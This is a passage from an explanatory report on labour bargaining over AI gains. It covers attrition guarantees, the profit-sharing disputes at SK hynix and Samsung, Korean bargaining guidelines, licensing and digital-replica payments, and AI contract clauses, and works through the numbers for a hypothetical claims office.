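The union has little power to press its demand soon because it cannot legally strike until its contract expires in 2028. It has had more success at other operators. Without industrial action, it won a commitment from Hutchison Ports not to automate during their current agreement, according to OHS Reps' *MUA Score Big Win at Hutchison Ports*. At VICT, another terminal operator, a new deal reduces average weekly hours and adds at least 42 permanent jobs, according to the Maritime Union of Australia's *Bargaining at VICT reaches historic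 conclusion*. If DP World automates and cuts its costs, these rivals may find such terms harder to renew.

At the claims office, a 34-hour week on full pay would save the owners nothing, so they would not buy the AI. A 37-hour week would divide the gain almost evenly. The office would need about 919 people, and the owners would save around $4.9m a year once the other 81 had left.

A temporary cut in hours would cost less. The office already pays its surplus staff under the no-dismissal guarantee, so it could share the spare time among everyone at no extra cost. The week would start at 34 hours, rise to about 36 after a year and 38 after two, and return to 40 after three, once attrition had reduced the workforce to 850. Members might resist the return to 40 hours.

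### When consent is worth buying

An employer will pay for consent only if the alternatives cost more. Suppose the claims office's contract has two years left and its rules block the AI until then. Waiting would cost the office $24m, and splitting that sum evenly with the workers would give each of them $12,000 for dropping the rules. If the office could get the same gain by moving the work to a contractor at an extra cost of $6m, it would pay no more than $6m for consent, and an even split would give each worker only $3,000. The offer could be even lower, because members would lose their jobs if the work moved.

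Dock employers find it unusually hard to avoid the union. A ship owner can use another port, but the ILA's contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, and a terminal cannot move inland. Hyundai could avoid its union more easily, because its first humanoid robots will go to Georgia, where the Korean union does not negotiate. That may help explain why 60 hours of strikes won the union higher pay and a promise to hire, but no guarantee of jobs.

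A claims office is closer to Hyundai than to a port because it can send its files anywhere. The union's consent is worth most when the office has a large backlog, needs its experienced staff to set up the AI, or has promised its insurers not to move the work. A contract that restricts outsourcing strengthens the union further, because the office then also needs the union's consent to outsource the work.

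An employer that needs the union's consent may still refuse to pay for it if it fears having to pay again. The Pacific employers reduced this risk by fixing the price until 1966 and keeping the subject out of the annual contract reviews. It is harder to fix the price of an AI buyout for that long, because neither side can know what the next system will do. A buyout that covers only the current system leaves the union something to sell later, but gives the employer less reason to invest now.

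### Present members and future ones

The Pacific agreement reserved its guarantees for "present fully registered" dockers, "minus attrition". Partially registered workers, known as B men, did the same work when there were not enough fully registered A men, but could not claim the new benefits, according to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* on Kris Yotam's wiki. B men would be the first to lose work to machines, since A men had first call on the available jobs. People who might later have become dockers also received nothing.

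An attrition guarantee has a similar effect. At the claims office it protects 150 people from dismissal, but it also keeps about 135 others from being hired over the next three years. Only the first group votes on the contract, which economists call a conflict between insiders and outsiders. The guarantee may therefore speed up the fall in hiring of young workers that American payroll records already show in occupations exposed to AI.

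Current members also have some reason to care about recruits. A unit that shrinks from 1,000 people to 850 collects less in dues, can do less harm by striking and has fewer people to support the next contract. Some unions have bargained for newcomers, as when the ILA won faster raises for new dockers and Hyundai's union won the 500 hires. The claims union could ask the office to fill every second vacancy. The surplus would then take about six and a half years to disappear instead of three, and the guarantee would cost roughly $28m, so members would probably have to accept a smaller raise in return.

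## Negotiating a fixed share of profit or licensing revenue

A union can also ask for a fixed share of the employer's profit. Unlike gainsharing, profit sharing needs no productivity baseline, and nobody has to decide how much of the profit came from AI. However, workers receive little or nothing in years when profit is low.

The biggest recent deals of this kind are in South Korea. AI data centres' huge demand for memory chips has made two chipmakers there, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, extraordinarily profitable. The profits came mostly from this demand, not from AI that helped staff work faster, but the companies and their unions still had to decide who should get them.

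### SK hynix's 10%

In September 2025 SK hynix agreed with its production workers to put 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool every year for ten years. Operating profit is what a firm earns from running its business, before interest and tax. The deal removed the company's previous cap on the bonus, which was half of annual salary. According to The Asia Business Daily, staff would receive 80% of each year's bonus at once and the other 20% over the following two years. Wages also rose by 6%. The talks took more than three months and 11 rounds, and the union held the first all-out protest rally in the company's history, but it did not strike.

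Profits then soared. By August 2026, forecasts put the year's operating profit at 250 trillion won ($179bn), which would create a pool of 25 trillion won for about 35,000 employees, or roughly 700m won ($510,000) each. Under the old cap, someone earning 100m won a year could have received at most 50m won.

Management now wanted to pay up to 70% of the bonus in shares. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* that the unions objected because the value of their members' pay would depend on the share price. Their concern was reasonable, because the price had fallen by almost half in the previous two months, from 2.9m won to 1.5m. They also complained that the company was changing a ten-year agreement after one year.

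The negotiators settled on 60% in shares and 40% in cash, and production workers voted it down by 7,535 to 7,510. The Korea Times' *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses* notes that staff could have taken up to 80% of the 2026 bonus in cash. The vote was therefore probably more about later years and broken promises than about the next payment.

The revised deal, which pays the bonus half in cash and half in shares, passed on 16 September with 57% in favour. It keeps the scheme until 2034 and lets the company defer up to 3% of wages when it makes a loss. Office and technical staff had already accepted the 60–40 version through their own union. According to *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026), they should also get the better terms. Some employees, angry about the shares, formed a fourth union, mainly to keep the bonus entirely in cash.

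### Samsung's strike deadline

In the Nash formula, a better offer at SK hynix raises the fallback of Samsung's chip workers, at least those SK hynix would hire. Samsung's staff could also see what SK hynix was paying and were angry about the gap. Membership of Samsung's largest union, the Super-Enterprise Union, grew from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026).

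Samsung's unions first asked for 20% of operating profit. In March 2026, 93.1% of those voting authorised a strike. After mediation failed, the Super-Enterprise Union called an 18-day strike, and the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, took the unusual step of joining the talks. The two sides signed an agreement on 20 May, about eight hours before the deadline.

Samsung agreed to pay chip staff a special bonus worth 10.5% of the chip business's earnings, with no cap, for ten years. JURIST put the total pool at 11.5% to 12%, a figure that probably includes Samsung's existing bonuses. In return, the company pays the special bonus only if the business meets performance targets, and pays it in shares that staff cannot sell immediately. The agreement also raises wages by an average of 6.2%.

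Nearly 74% of more than 62,000 voters approved Samsung's bonus deal on 27 May. About 78,000 employees were in line for roughly $370,000 each in 2026, according to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026).

| | SK hynix, 2025 | SK hynix, 2026 | Samsung chip staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 10% of operating profit | 10% of operating profit | 10.5% of chip earnings |
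| Cap | None | None | None |
| Form | Cash | Half cash, half shares | Shares with a lock-up |
| Condition | Operating profit | Operating profit | Performance targets |
| Length | Ten years | Until 2034 | Ten years |

### How the deal split Samsung's unions

Staff in Samsung's phone and home appliance divisions received much less, in shares worth 6m won (about $4,400), as 박 (2026) reports in *'N% 성과급'에 선 그은 정부…노동계·경제계 모두 반발*. The South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026) describes a 100-fold gap and a campaign for "same company, same rights". Samsung defends the difference by pointing to the divisions' financial results.

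Chip workers make up just over 60% of the workforce, so a deal that gave them most of the money could easily win a company-wide vote. The ratification vote is therefore weak evidence that the minority accepted the terms. Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) reports that about 18,000 members had left the Super-Enterprise Union by 4 June and that the union lost its majority status. Two rival unions each grew to more than 20,000 members. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* that one of them, which represents device staff, has since demanded 1,000 Samsung shares per employee.

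The dispute was still open in December 2026. A court had dismissed an attempt by Donghaeng, the device workers' union, to suspend the agreement, because Donghaeng had left the joint bargaining team before the ratification vote. The National Samsung Electronics Union then voted to reject the chip bonus clause, demand new talks and prepare legal action. Turnout was 55%, and more than 96% of voters backed each measure. All the union's delegates from the chip division resigned in protest.

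This union believes it has a better case than Donghaeng because it stayed on the bargaining team. It also questions whether it ever gave the Super-Enterprise Union authority to create a new bonus. The Super-Enterprise Union replies that the other union helped negotiate the agreement and later urged Samsung to carry it out. Samsung is due to pay the bonus in early 2027. It began the formal process for the 2027 talks on 1 December, and the Super-Enterprise Union wants to bargain alone, iNews24 reports.

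A claims office could split the same way. Suppose AI adds $10m a year to the profit of a motor department with 400 staff and $2m to the profit of the other departments, which have 600. If each group received 10% of its own gain, motor handlers would get $2,500 each and the others $333. A single pool with the same 10% share would give everyone $1,200. The motor handlers could argue that they earned the larger bonus, but their colleagues could answer that management chose where to install the AI first. A union that expects to need everyone's support in the next dispute has good reason to prefer the single pool.

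### Whether Korean unions can strike for a share of profit

In March 2026 South Korea's amended trade union law, widely known as the Yellow Envelope law, came into force. It widened the scope of labour disputes to include management decisions that affect working conditions, which left employers and unions unsure what they had to bargain over. The labour ministry tried to settle the question on 3 September with guidelines on bonuses, investment and new technology.

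Under the guidelines, a company may bargain with a union over a bonus set at a fixed percentage of profit but does not have to, and the union cannot seek official mediation or strike to get one. The Korea Times' *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining* (2026) reports the ministry's reasoning that such demands could harm third parties, including shareholders, and restrict business decisions too much. The same rule covers bonuses tied to sales or net income, the profit left after interest and tax.

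A union can still insist on bargaining over a bonus set as a percentage of salary or as a fixed sum, and can strike over it. At the claims office, bargaining would be mandatory over a bonus of $2,200 each, or 3.7% of salary, but not over 10% of the $22m profit. Both demands would cost the employer the same in the first year. The bonus would not rise with profit afterwards, so the union would have to bargain for a new figure each year.

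Employers also don't have to bargain over the decision to adopt AI, but they must bargain over its effects on reassignment, job security, hours and safety once a change in working conditions is objectively foreseeable. The law firm Shin & Kim doubts that this distinction will do much more than delay disputes, since such decisions so often lead to reassignments.

The guidelines took effect immediately but do not bind the courts (Lim, 2026, *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*). The ministry can influence mediation, and it holds that an employer does not commit an unfair labour practice by refusing to discuss a fixed share of profit. If a union strikes anyway, Supreme Court precedent will determine whether the strike is lawful, according to Cho (2026) in *Can't Strike Because of 'N% Performance Bonuses'*. The labour minister said Samsung's planned strike would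 have been illegal if the guidelines had been in force, but no court has tested that view.

A February ruling by the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) gives the ministry some support. Two retired employees of a chipmaker, which a labour consultancy's case list identifies as SK hynix, wanted their bonuses counted as wages in their severance pay. The court refused, reasoning that operating profit depends heavily on capital, markets and management decisions, which workers cannot control. The company's profit-based bonuses had ranged from nothing to 50% of salary between 2005 and 2015, and the court saw no sign that the quality or amount of work had varied that much.

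But the court was deciding what counts towards severance, not what unions may strike over. It also relied partly on the fact that the company made its bonus agreements one year at a time and could decline to make one, as it did in 2001 and 2009. A ten-year agreement doesn't have to be renewed each year.

The ministry says existing agreements remain valid and that it will not apply the guidelines to them retroactively, so Samsung's and SK hynix's deals stand. Financial News' *Mandatory Bargaining Over 'n% Performance Bonuses' Not Allowed* (2026) nevertheless predicts arguments over how to interpret the guidelines in the next round of talks. A union that already has a profit share can keep it until the agreement ends, but a union seeking its first now needs an employer willing to negotiate one.

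Unions, employers and shareholders all object to parts of this arrangement:

- The Federation of Korean Trade Unions calls the distinction between profit and salary arbitrary. It expects unions to make fresh demands for a fixed amount every year, so the guidelines would multiply disputes that a long-term formula might have settled.
- Business groups want the ministry to go further and bar strikes over reassignments that follow new technology. They also fear that unions will pursue the same money through basic pay. Shin & Kim asks whether a union that demanded 500% of salary because of huge profits would be breaking the guidelines, and finds no clear answer.
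- A group of small shareholders argues that managers cannot promise a fixed share of operating profit without a shareholder vote. In July it accused the chief executives of both chipmakers of criminal breach of trust. Police have opened investigations, according to 张, in *韩国警方立案调查三星、SK海力士CEO，涉嫌“绩效奖金”方面的背信罪*, which does not mean that they found wrongdoing.

The industry minister said in August that the government was discussing a law to require shareholder approval, as Nam (2026) reports in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*. The minister argued that shareholders bear the risk and had been absent from the debate. President Lee Jae Myung said in July that disputes over a fixed share of operating profit should not be treated as labour disputes. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions called the president's comments irresponsible and said that negotiating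 how to share the fruits of work is one of a union's most basic functions.

The shareholders' argument is stronger against these particular deals than against bonuses in general. An ordinary raise also leaves less for the owners, and they don't vote on it. A profit share protects them in a slump because, unlike wages, it shrinks with profit. But SK hynix promised a tenth of its operating profit for ten years without a cap, before anyone knew that a single year's share could reach 25 trillion won. Owners could reasonably want a say in a commitment of that size.

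American unions face no equivalent restriction. US law treats profit-sharing bonuses as a form of pay, so a union can insist on bargaining over them and can strike if talks fail and its contract has expired.

### What 10% would be worth at a claims office

If the claims office keeps pay at $60,000, its profit with AI is $22m, and a 10% share gives each of the 1,000 workers $2,200. If revenue then falls by $15m (14%) while costs stay the same, profit falls to $7m and each worker's bonus falls by 68% to $700.

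SK hynix's 10% is worth over 200 times as much per head. The bonus per worker is

b = sΠ / N

where s is the workers' percentage, Π is profit and N is the number of workers. SK hynix's forecast profit comes to about $5.1m per employee, against $22,000 at the claims office. A chipmaker earns its money with extremely expensive factories and relatively few people, and in 2026 it could sell its chips at a huge profit. The claims office spends most of its value added on pay.

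The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that demands for large bonuses have spread to carmakers and heavy industry. Unions there may copy Samsung's percentage, but few of their employers will have nearly as much profit per worker as Samsung. The claims union should start from the amount it wants and work back to the percentage. The office would have to share 27% of its profit to pay each worker $6,000, the amount an even split of the AI gain would bring.

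Even the $2,200 overstates what workers would receive from the AI gain, because $1,000 of it would come from each worker's share of a tenth of the $10m that the office already earned before AI. AI adds only the other $1,200, a tenth of the $12,000 gain per worker.

### Choosing which profit to share

Operating profit is usually the best base for workers. Suppose the claims office pays $2m in interest and a quarter of the remaining $20m in tax. Its net income is then $15m, and 10% of that gives workers $1,500 each instead of $2,200. The union could make up the difference by asking for 14.7% of net income. But the owners could later shrink net income by having the office borrow from a sister company at a high interest rate, which would not change operating profit.

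Employers' better objection is that operating profit ignores the cost of the owners' capital, so even a 10% share can bring back the hold-up problem. Suppose a second AI system would add $2.1m a year to operating profit, but the owners could earn $2m by investing the money elsewhere. Giving workers 10% of the $2.1m would leave the owners with $1.89m, so the system would be a bad investment. If the contract deducts the $2m first, workers share $10,000 and the owners still earn $90,000 more than they would elsewhere.

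SK hynix used this kind of measure from 2006. According to the Supreme Court, it shared a fraction of "economic value added", meaning operating profit after tax and a charge for capital. The company and the union had to agree each year on the rate of that charge. A higher rate makes the pool smaller, so a union that accepts this base should fix the rate, or the method for setting it, for the whole contract.

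A contract can also share only the profit above a set threshold. If the claims office paid workers half of all profit above $10m, each worker's bonus would be $6,000 when profit was $22m. This matches the even split, and the owners would first receive as much as they earned before the AI. The table compares three designs.

| Design | Profit of $7m | Profit of $22m | Profit of $40m |
|---|---|---|---|
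| 10% of all profit | $700 | $2,200 | $4,000 |
| 10% of all profit, at most $3,000 each | $700 | $2,200 | $3,000 |
| 50% of profit above $10m | none | $6,000 | $15,000 |

The threshold design gives workers much more of the gain from AI but leaves them nothing in a bad year. It should also trouble an employer less than it first appears, since the owners lose nothing unless profit rises. But they give up half of any later gain, including gains from their own new investments.

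A cap on profit sharing matters only when profits are very high, so an employer that expects modest profits may give it up for little in return. SK hynix gave up its cap in 2025, and by the next summer it was trying to pay most of the bonus in shares. A union should ask for an uncapped share early, before it is clear how profitable the AI can be, and expect the employer to try to reopen the terms if profits far exceed the forecast.

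### Cash, shares and delayed payments

Shares expose workers to risk they may not want. Suppose the claims office paid half of the $2,200 in shares and the price then fell by 49%, as SK hynix's did in the summer of 2026. Each worker would lose about $540. Workers could avoid the loss by selling at once, but not if a lock-up made them wait. They also depend on the same company for their wages, so the shares would lose value just when their jobs were least secure.

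Employers like paying staff in shares because it keeps cash in the business and gives staff an interest in its long-term success. Shareholders may prefer it too, although giving staff shares that the company bought back earlier costs the owners as much as paying cash. If nobody trades the claims office's shares, workers cannot easily value or sell them, so a union there would do better to insist on cash.

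In return for accepting shares, workers might ask for a pricing rule like the one SK hynix offered in the first 2026 deal in Korea. The company would have set the number of shares using the lowest closing price among three dates, which gives staff more shares if the price differs between those dates. Members still rejected the deal, but the rule would be worth having in a contract with a similar mix of cash and shares.

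Delaying part of the bonus smooths it only slightly. Suppose the claims office pays 80% at once and 10% in each of the next two years. A worker who earns a $2,200 bonus in the first year and $700 in the second receives $1,760 and then $780. The delay does more to keep people from leaving, if those who leave lose their delayed payments. A union would want retired and dismissed workers to keep theirs, because otherwise the office could save money by cutting jobs.

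### Job cuts and losses

A profit share does not protect jobs. If the number of claims is fixed and the office uses AI to cut its workforce from 1,000 to 854, profit rises to $18.8m. A tenth of that, divided among the remaining workers, is $2,200 each, the same as if the office had grown and kept everyone, while the 146 who left receive nothing.

Existing staff may also come to see recruits as a cost. If SK hynix hired another 1,000 people and profit did not change, each employee's bonus would fall by about 20m won, or $14,000. The union can reduce this conflict by fixing the bonus per person for a given level of profit, so that the pool grows with each hire, though each recruit would then cost the employer more.

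The agreement also needs a rule for losses. Suppose the claims office loses $5m one year and earns $22m the next. If the bonus is calculated separately for each year, each worker receives nothing in the first year and $2,200 in the second. If the office may carry the loss forward, the second year's bonus is 10% of $17m, or $1,700 each. Owners can fairly say that they earned only $17m over the two years, but workers can answer that they already went without a bonus in the first.

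Bad years are harder on workers under SK hynix's 2026 deal, which lets the company defer up to 3% of their wages. At the claims office that would be $1,800 per person, more than 80% of the bonus in a $22m year. A deferral is a loan from staff to the employer, so a union that agrees to one should also negotiate when the employer must repay it and what happens if the firm fails.

Because of this risk, a profit share should be worth more on average than the raise it replaces. If profits of $22m and $7m were equally likely, the 10% share would average $1,450 a year. Many workers with rent to pay would rather have a guaranteed $1,200. The office might offer the higher average to avoid a fixed cost it would struggle to meet in a bad year. Lower fixed costs would also make it less likely to cut jobs. Both sides can therefore gain by combining a modest raise with a profit share.

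### Shares of AI licensing revenue

An employer can also make money from AI by selling access to work its staff have already done. Newspapers license their articles to AI companies, which use them to train models or answer questions. The newspaper has already paid to produce the articles, so most of the fee is profit, and the union can bargain over the fee separately from the rest of the business.

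The French newspaper Le Monde signed such a licence with OpenAI in March 2024 and gives its journalists a quarter of this kind of revenue. Since 2019, French law has given press publishers a right to payment when online services reuse their articles, and has entitled journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" part of the money. Legislators left publishers and unions to agree on the fraction, so Le Monde's journalists had to bargain only over the size of their share.

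Revenue is easier to check than profit, because there are no costs to argue about. Suppose a newspaper with 500 journalists licenses its articles for $10m a year. A quarter of that, split equally, would give each journalist $5,000, even if the newspaper lost money overall. The publisher pays all the costs of negotiating the licence and defending its rights in court, so it may want to deduct them first.

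The main weakness of a share of licensing revenue is that an AI company can pay the employer in ways other than a licence fee. Suppose the supplier of the claims system wants to train on the office's past decisions, and the insurers and the law allow it. If the supplier pays a $2m licence fee, the workers' quarter comes to $500 each. If it takes $2m off the office's software bill instead, the office is just as well off, but licensing revenue is zero and the workers get nothing from the clause. The contract should therefore count discounts, free software and shares in the AI company as licensing revenue, at their market value.

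A licence fee may also be a one-off payment. Once a model has learned from the claims records, the supplier may not need to pay for them again, while the system keeps doing the work. Workers who expect AI to replace part of their work may prefer a payment each time it does that work.

### Payment for use in Hollywood

Actors have bargained for payments of this sort. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract with the studios, which ended a strike of nearly four months, covers digital replicas, computer-generated versions of an actor's voice or likeness. The terms depend on how the studio makes the replica:

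- If an actor takes part in creating it during a job, the studio generally pays for the days the actor would have needed to give the same performance in person. The replica's work also counts towards residuals, the payments actors receive when a production is shown again.
- If the studio makes the replica from existing material without the actor's participation, it needs consent and has to negotiate a price with the actor. The contract sets no minimum.
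- If the studio uses a synthetic performer, an AI character that is not recognisable as any real actor, it must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment. The contract guarantees no money.

The rate for replicas made on the job is generous, because the actor receives about as much as if the studio had not used AI. The studio can still save on sets, travel and scheduling, but it has little reason to use a replica just to cut the actor's pay. The terms for synthetic performers are weaker, so they remain a cheaper alternative when audiences do not care who plays a part.

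The 2023 contracts set no price for training AI. The Writers Guild, which represents film and television writers, settled for a clause that reserved its right to argue that using writers' scripts for training is prohibited. The clause brought members no income.

SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract runs for four years, so any price it sets for AI use has to last until 2030. A fixed fee per use could look very low by then if AI becomes much cheaper and studios use it much more widely, although total payments would grow with use.

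The claims union could ask for the same kind of payment. Suppose the AI settles 315,000 simple claims a year that would each have taken a handler one hour. At $33 an hour, the actors' replica rule would cost the office about $10.5m, nearly all of the $12m gain. A flat fee of $5 a claim would cost about $1.6m and pay each worker $1,575. The total would rise if the AI took over more of the work, and workers would be paid even in a year when the office made no profit.

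The office would have little reason to agree to the higher rate. A studio that wants a particular actor's face needs that actor's consent, but a claims system learns from thousands of handlers' decisions and doesn't imitate any one handler. If the staff refused to let the supplier train on their work, the supplier could probably buy similar records from another office.

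## Writing the agreement and enforcing it

A union that has won a share of the gains still has to write it into a contract that the employer cannot easily avoid, and it will find few models to copy. Unions have negotiated many AI clauses in the past few years, but most cover notice, privacy and job protection, and very few require employers to pay workers anything.

### What AI clauses contain so far

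UNI Europa, a federation of European service-sector unions, surveyed 148 of its members in 32 countries for a 2024 study. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026) reports that only 20% had an agreement on AI, while 42% were in talks on the subject. Their usual priorities were data protection, privacy and the right to challenge automated decisions. More agreements have followed, especially in Italy and in Spain, where a national framework requires new agreements to include terms on AI or digital technology. Birte Dedden of UNI Europa wants agreements to redistribute the benefits of AI, but the Italian safeguards she praises are limits on surveillance, openness about how systems decide, and human oversight.

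Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 US contracts for *Negotiating Tech*, an inventory from the University of California, Berkeley's Labor Center, and collected technology clauses from over 175 of them. These counts don't show how common AI clauses are, because the inventory covers workplace technology in general and includes long-standing rules. Its summary lists three strategies, which are winning rights and protections, shaping how employers introduce technology, and setting up joint governance, but it does not list sharing the proceeds from new technology.

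Journalists have been the fastest to negotiate AI terms. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that the NewsGuild, their main American union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. *It's in Your Contract*, from the NewsGuild's parent union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), gave an earlier count of 58. Clauses that pay workers are much rarer and tend to be narrow, like journalists' share of licensing revenue at Le Monde or Hollywood's payments for digital replicas.

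Many union members don't know whether their contracts cover automated management or monitoring. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth report *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*. About 38% said their contract had at least one clause on these practices, and 42% did not know. The most common clause, which 23% reported, required the employer to give notice.

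The survey cannot show whether employers obey these clauses, since it records only what members believe. Members who reported a clause were more likely to say they had a say over technology at work, but this might be because people who follow union business closely tend to report both. Members were also about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause where the union had prepared to strike. This may mean that employers concede technology clauses under pressure, though the survey cannot prove it. Members are the most likely to notice a breach, so a union that wins a clause also has to teach them what it says.

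### What US law makes an employer negotiate

In American bargaining, most lawful topics other than mandatory subjects such as pay and hours are permissive. Either side may raise a permissive topic, but neither may hold up the contract to get its way on it. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958).

A bonus that shares the gain from AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining, like profit sharing, while a seat on the committee that chooses the AI supplier is probably a permissive one. The claims union can ask for the seat, but striking over it could make the whole strike unlawful.

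Whether an employer must bargain over the decision to use AI, and not only over its effects, depends largely on its motive. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's, because the aim was to cut labour costs and the company's basic operation did not change. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court held that a firm did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business.

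If the claims office used AI to settle the same claims with 854 people, the case would look like *Fibreboard*. If it used AI to sell insurers a new fraud-detection service, it could argue that it was changing the direction of its business. Many projects will do both. By early 2026, the National Labor Relations Board had not decided a case on layoffs caused by AI. Some unions have withdrawn test cases because they feared that President Trump's appointees to the board would set a bad precedent.

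Either way, the office would have to bargain over the effects of layoffs, but only after it had made its decision, when the union would have much less to trade. A contract that requires talks before the decision is therefore better for the union than the legal default.

A contract can also weaken that default. Most contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists decisions the employer may make alone. Vedder, a law firm, describes a company that installed security cameras without bargaining. A judge first ruled for the company because its contract let it "implement changes in equipment". The judge applied a 2019 test, announced in the NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*, that lets an employer act alone if the contract's wording covers the change. Under that test, a right to change equipment might well cover an AI system.

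In 2024 the board reversed the ruling and went back to an older rule, under which a union gives up its right to bargain only if the contract says so clearly and unmistakably, as NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard* explains. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority*, another law firm's analysis, includes this rule among the precedents that the board's new Republican majority may overturn. The majority has already reversed a precedent on a different subject, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The claims union should therefore have the contract say that nothing in the management-rights clause lets the office introduce or extend AI except under the terms on AI.

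A no-strike clause usually comes with a promise to send disputes about the contract to an arbitrator. In *Textile Workers v. Lincoln Mills* (1957), the Supreme Court described the employer's promise to arbitrate as what the union gets in return for its promise not to strike. If the no-strike clause covers every dispute but the arbitration clause leaves out AI, the union can neither strike over AI nor get an arbitrator's ruling on it until the contract expires.

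### Politico, ZeniMax and Kaiser Permanente

Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially change jobs or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

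Politico then launched two AI products without notice. One published live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other wrote policy reports for subscribers. An arbitrator found that both breached the contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). No editor had checked the text, which contained errors that newsroom standards would not have allowed. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that, after months of further talks, the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries.

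These accounts come from the winning side, but the outcome is clear enough. The clause worked because it set out steps an arbitrator could check, such as 60 days' notice. But enforcement was slow, taking 15 months from the union's grievances in August 2024 to the ruling in November 2025. Unauthorised AI at the claims office would be worth $15m over that period.

A shutdown suited the journalists, whose complaint was partly about quality. Claims handlers who want a share of $12m would gain nothing from switching the system off. But a shutdown order would cost the office up to $1m a month, so a credible threat of one would give it a reason to offer money instead.

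Workers at ZeniMax, a video-game company that Microsoft owns, won a clause requiring that AI support workers, not replace them. Management must also notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools, Axios reports. CWA says other union contracts at Microsoft require notice when AI affects members' work. If the claims office had a similar clause and stopped filling vacancies because AI did the work, the union would have to persuade an arbitrator that AI had "replaced" someone. If talks over a new tool reached an impasse, the office could probably deploy it anyway, unless the contract sent such disputes to arbitration.

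Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit American health insurer and hospital group, agreed terms on AI in 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. A joint group spent more than 150 hours on AI, using interest-based bargaining, in which the two sides explain what they need before they propose terms. The main dispute was over when the unions would become involved. They wanted to take part as soon as managers identified a problem that AI might solve. Management doubted that this was practical, because some plans were confidential and many parts of the organisation made their own technology decisions.

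Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) creates a task force of five union and five management members, which will discuss plans for AI and make recommendations but cannot block a project. More than 3,500 existing teams of staff and managers will also suggest uses for AI. The employer must tell the union about any new AI that monitors productivity or performance, and disputes over this duty go through the local contracts' procedures. The text gives workers no share of the gains and refers to an older agreement for job security.

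The two sides settled the AI terms in August 2025, but the pay talks lasted until spring 2026 and involved two work stoppages, one of them a five-week strike in California and Hawaii, according to Kaiser Permanente (2026). Negotiating AI separately probably made agreement easier, but it also meant the unions promised to cooperate on AI without saying what they wanted in return.

Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, though Kochan is close to the project, having presented the framework behind it to both sides in 2024. They also acknowledge that success depends on work still to come, such as training the teams and choosing task-force members who control technology spending. One of the unions, OFNHP, which represents health workers in Oregon, was more concerned with enforcement. It told members that moving pay, benefits and working conditions into local contracts would let it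 file grievances when Kaiser broke those terms (OFNHP, 2026).

### Why employers refuse AI clauses

Many employers won't put AI in a contract at all. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that unions of dockers, health workers and teachers in British Columbia have all been refused. Chris Hudson, a vice-president at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, argued that AI changes too quickly for the two sides to agree on wording, and that the institute already had its own council to oversee it. The staff union was not persuaded, but it dropped its AI proposals to settle because they were not a top priority.

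Hudson's argument is strongest against rules about particular tools, which may be obsolete before the contract ends. But a local film union's contract in the same province defines machine learning, generative AI and deep learning, partly in wording from 2023, and the union's representative says the language still works, though it needs revision. Hudson's argument is weak against a clause that shares money, because a formula based on value added works the same way regardless of the technology.

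Kaiser's managers also wanted to adopt AI quickly to stay competitive, and feared that early consultation would slow them down. Employers can reasonably worry, too, that a narrow duty to give notice will grow into a veto. A 60-day delay would cost the claims office about $2m, unless the office could use that time to test the system.

An arbitrator may also decide that new wording is unnecessary. On 17 August 2026, an Ontario arbitration board set the terms of a two-year agreement for 14,000 staff represented by the union OPSEU at 57 hospitals. The union had asked for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. The board refused because it held that the agreement's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

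The ruling went against OPSEU, but the board's reasoning may still be useful to the union. If a hospital brings in AI without following the technological change article, the union can quote the board's reading of that article. How much that helps depends on what the article requires. The ruling also came more than 16 months into a 24-month agreement, so the union can raise the subject again soon.

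### The clauses a gain-sharing deal needs

CUPE, Canada's largest public-sector union, tells its local branches that no single clause can protect workers from AI, and that they should review the whole agreement. The same advice applies to a union that wants a share of the gains, because most of its clauses exist to stop the employer from avoiding the one that pays workers their share.

The contract first has to define AI, or the employer could call a new system an ordinary software update. Naming particular systems, as Italian unions do, makes the rules clear, but the list soon goes out of date. The safest wording therefore combines a general definition with a few examples and covers updates to existing software.

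Advance notice leaves time to record how the work is done before the office changes it. Politico's clause covers only tools that materially affect jobs, so the employer first decides whether it has to give notice. A simpler rule would require notice of any use of AI on live claims.

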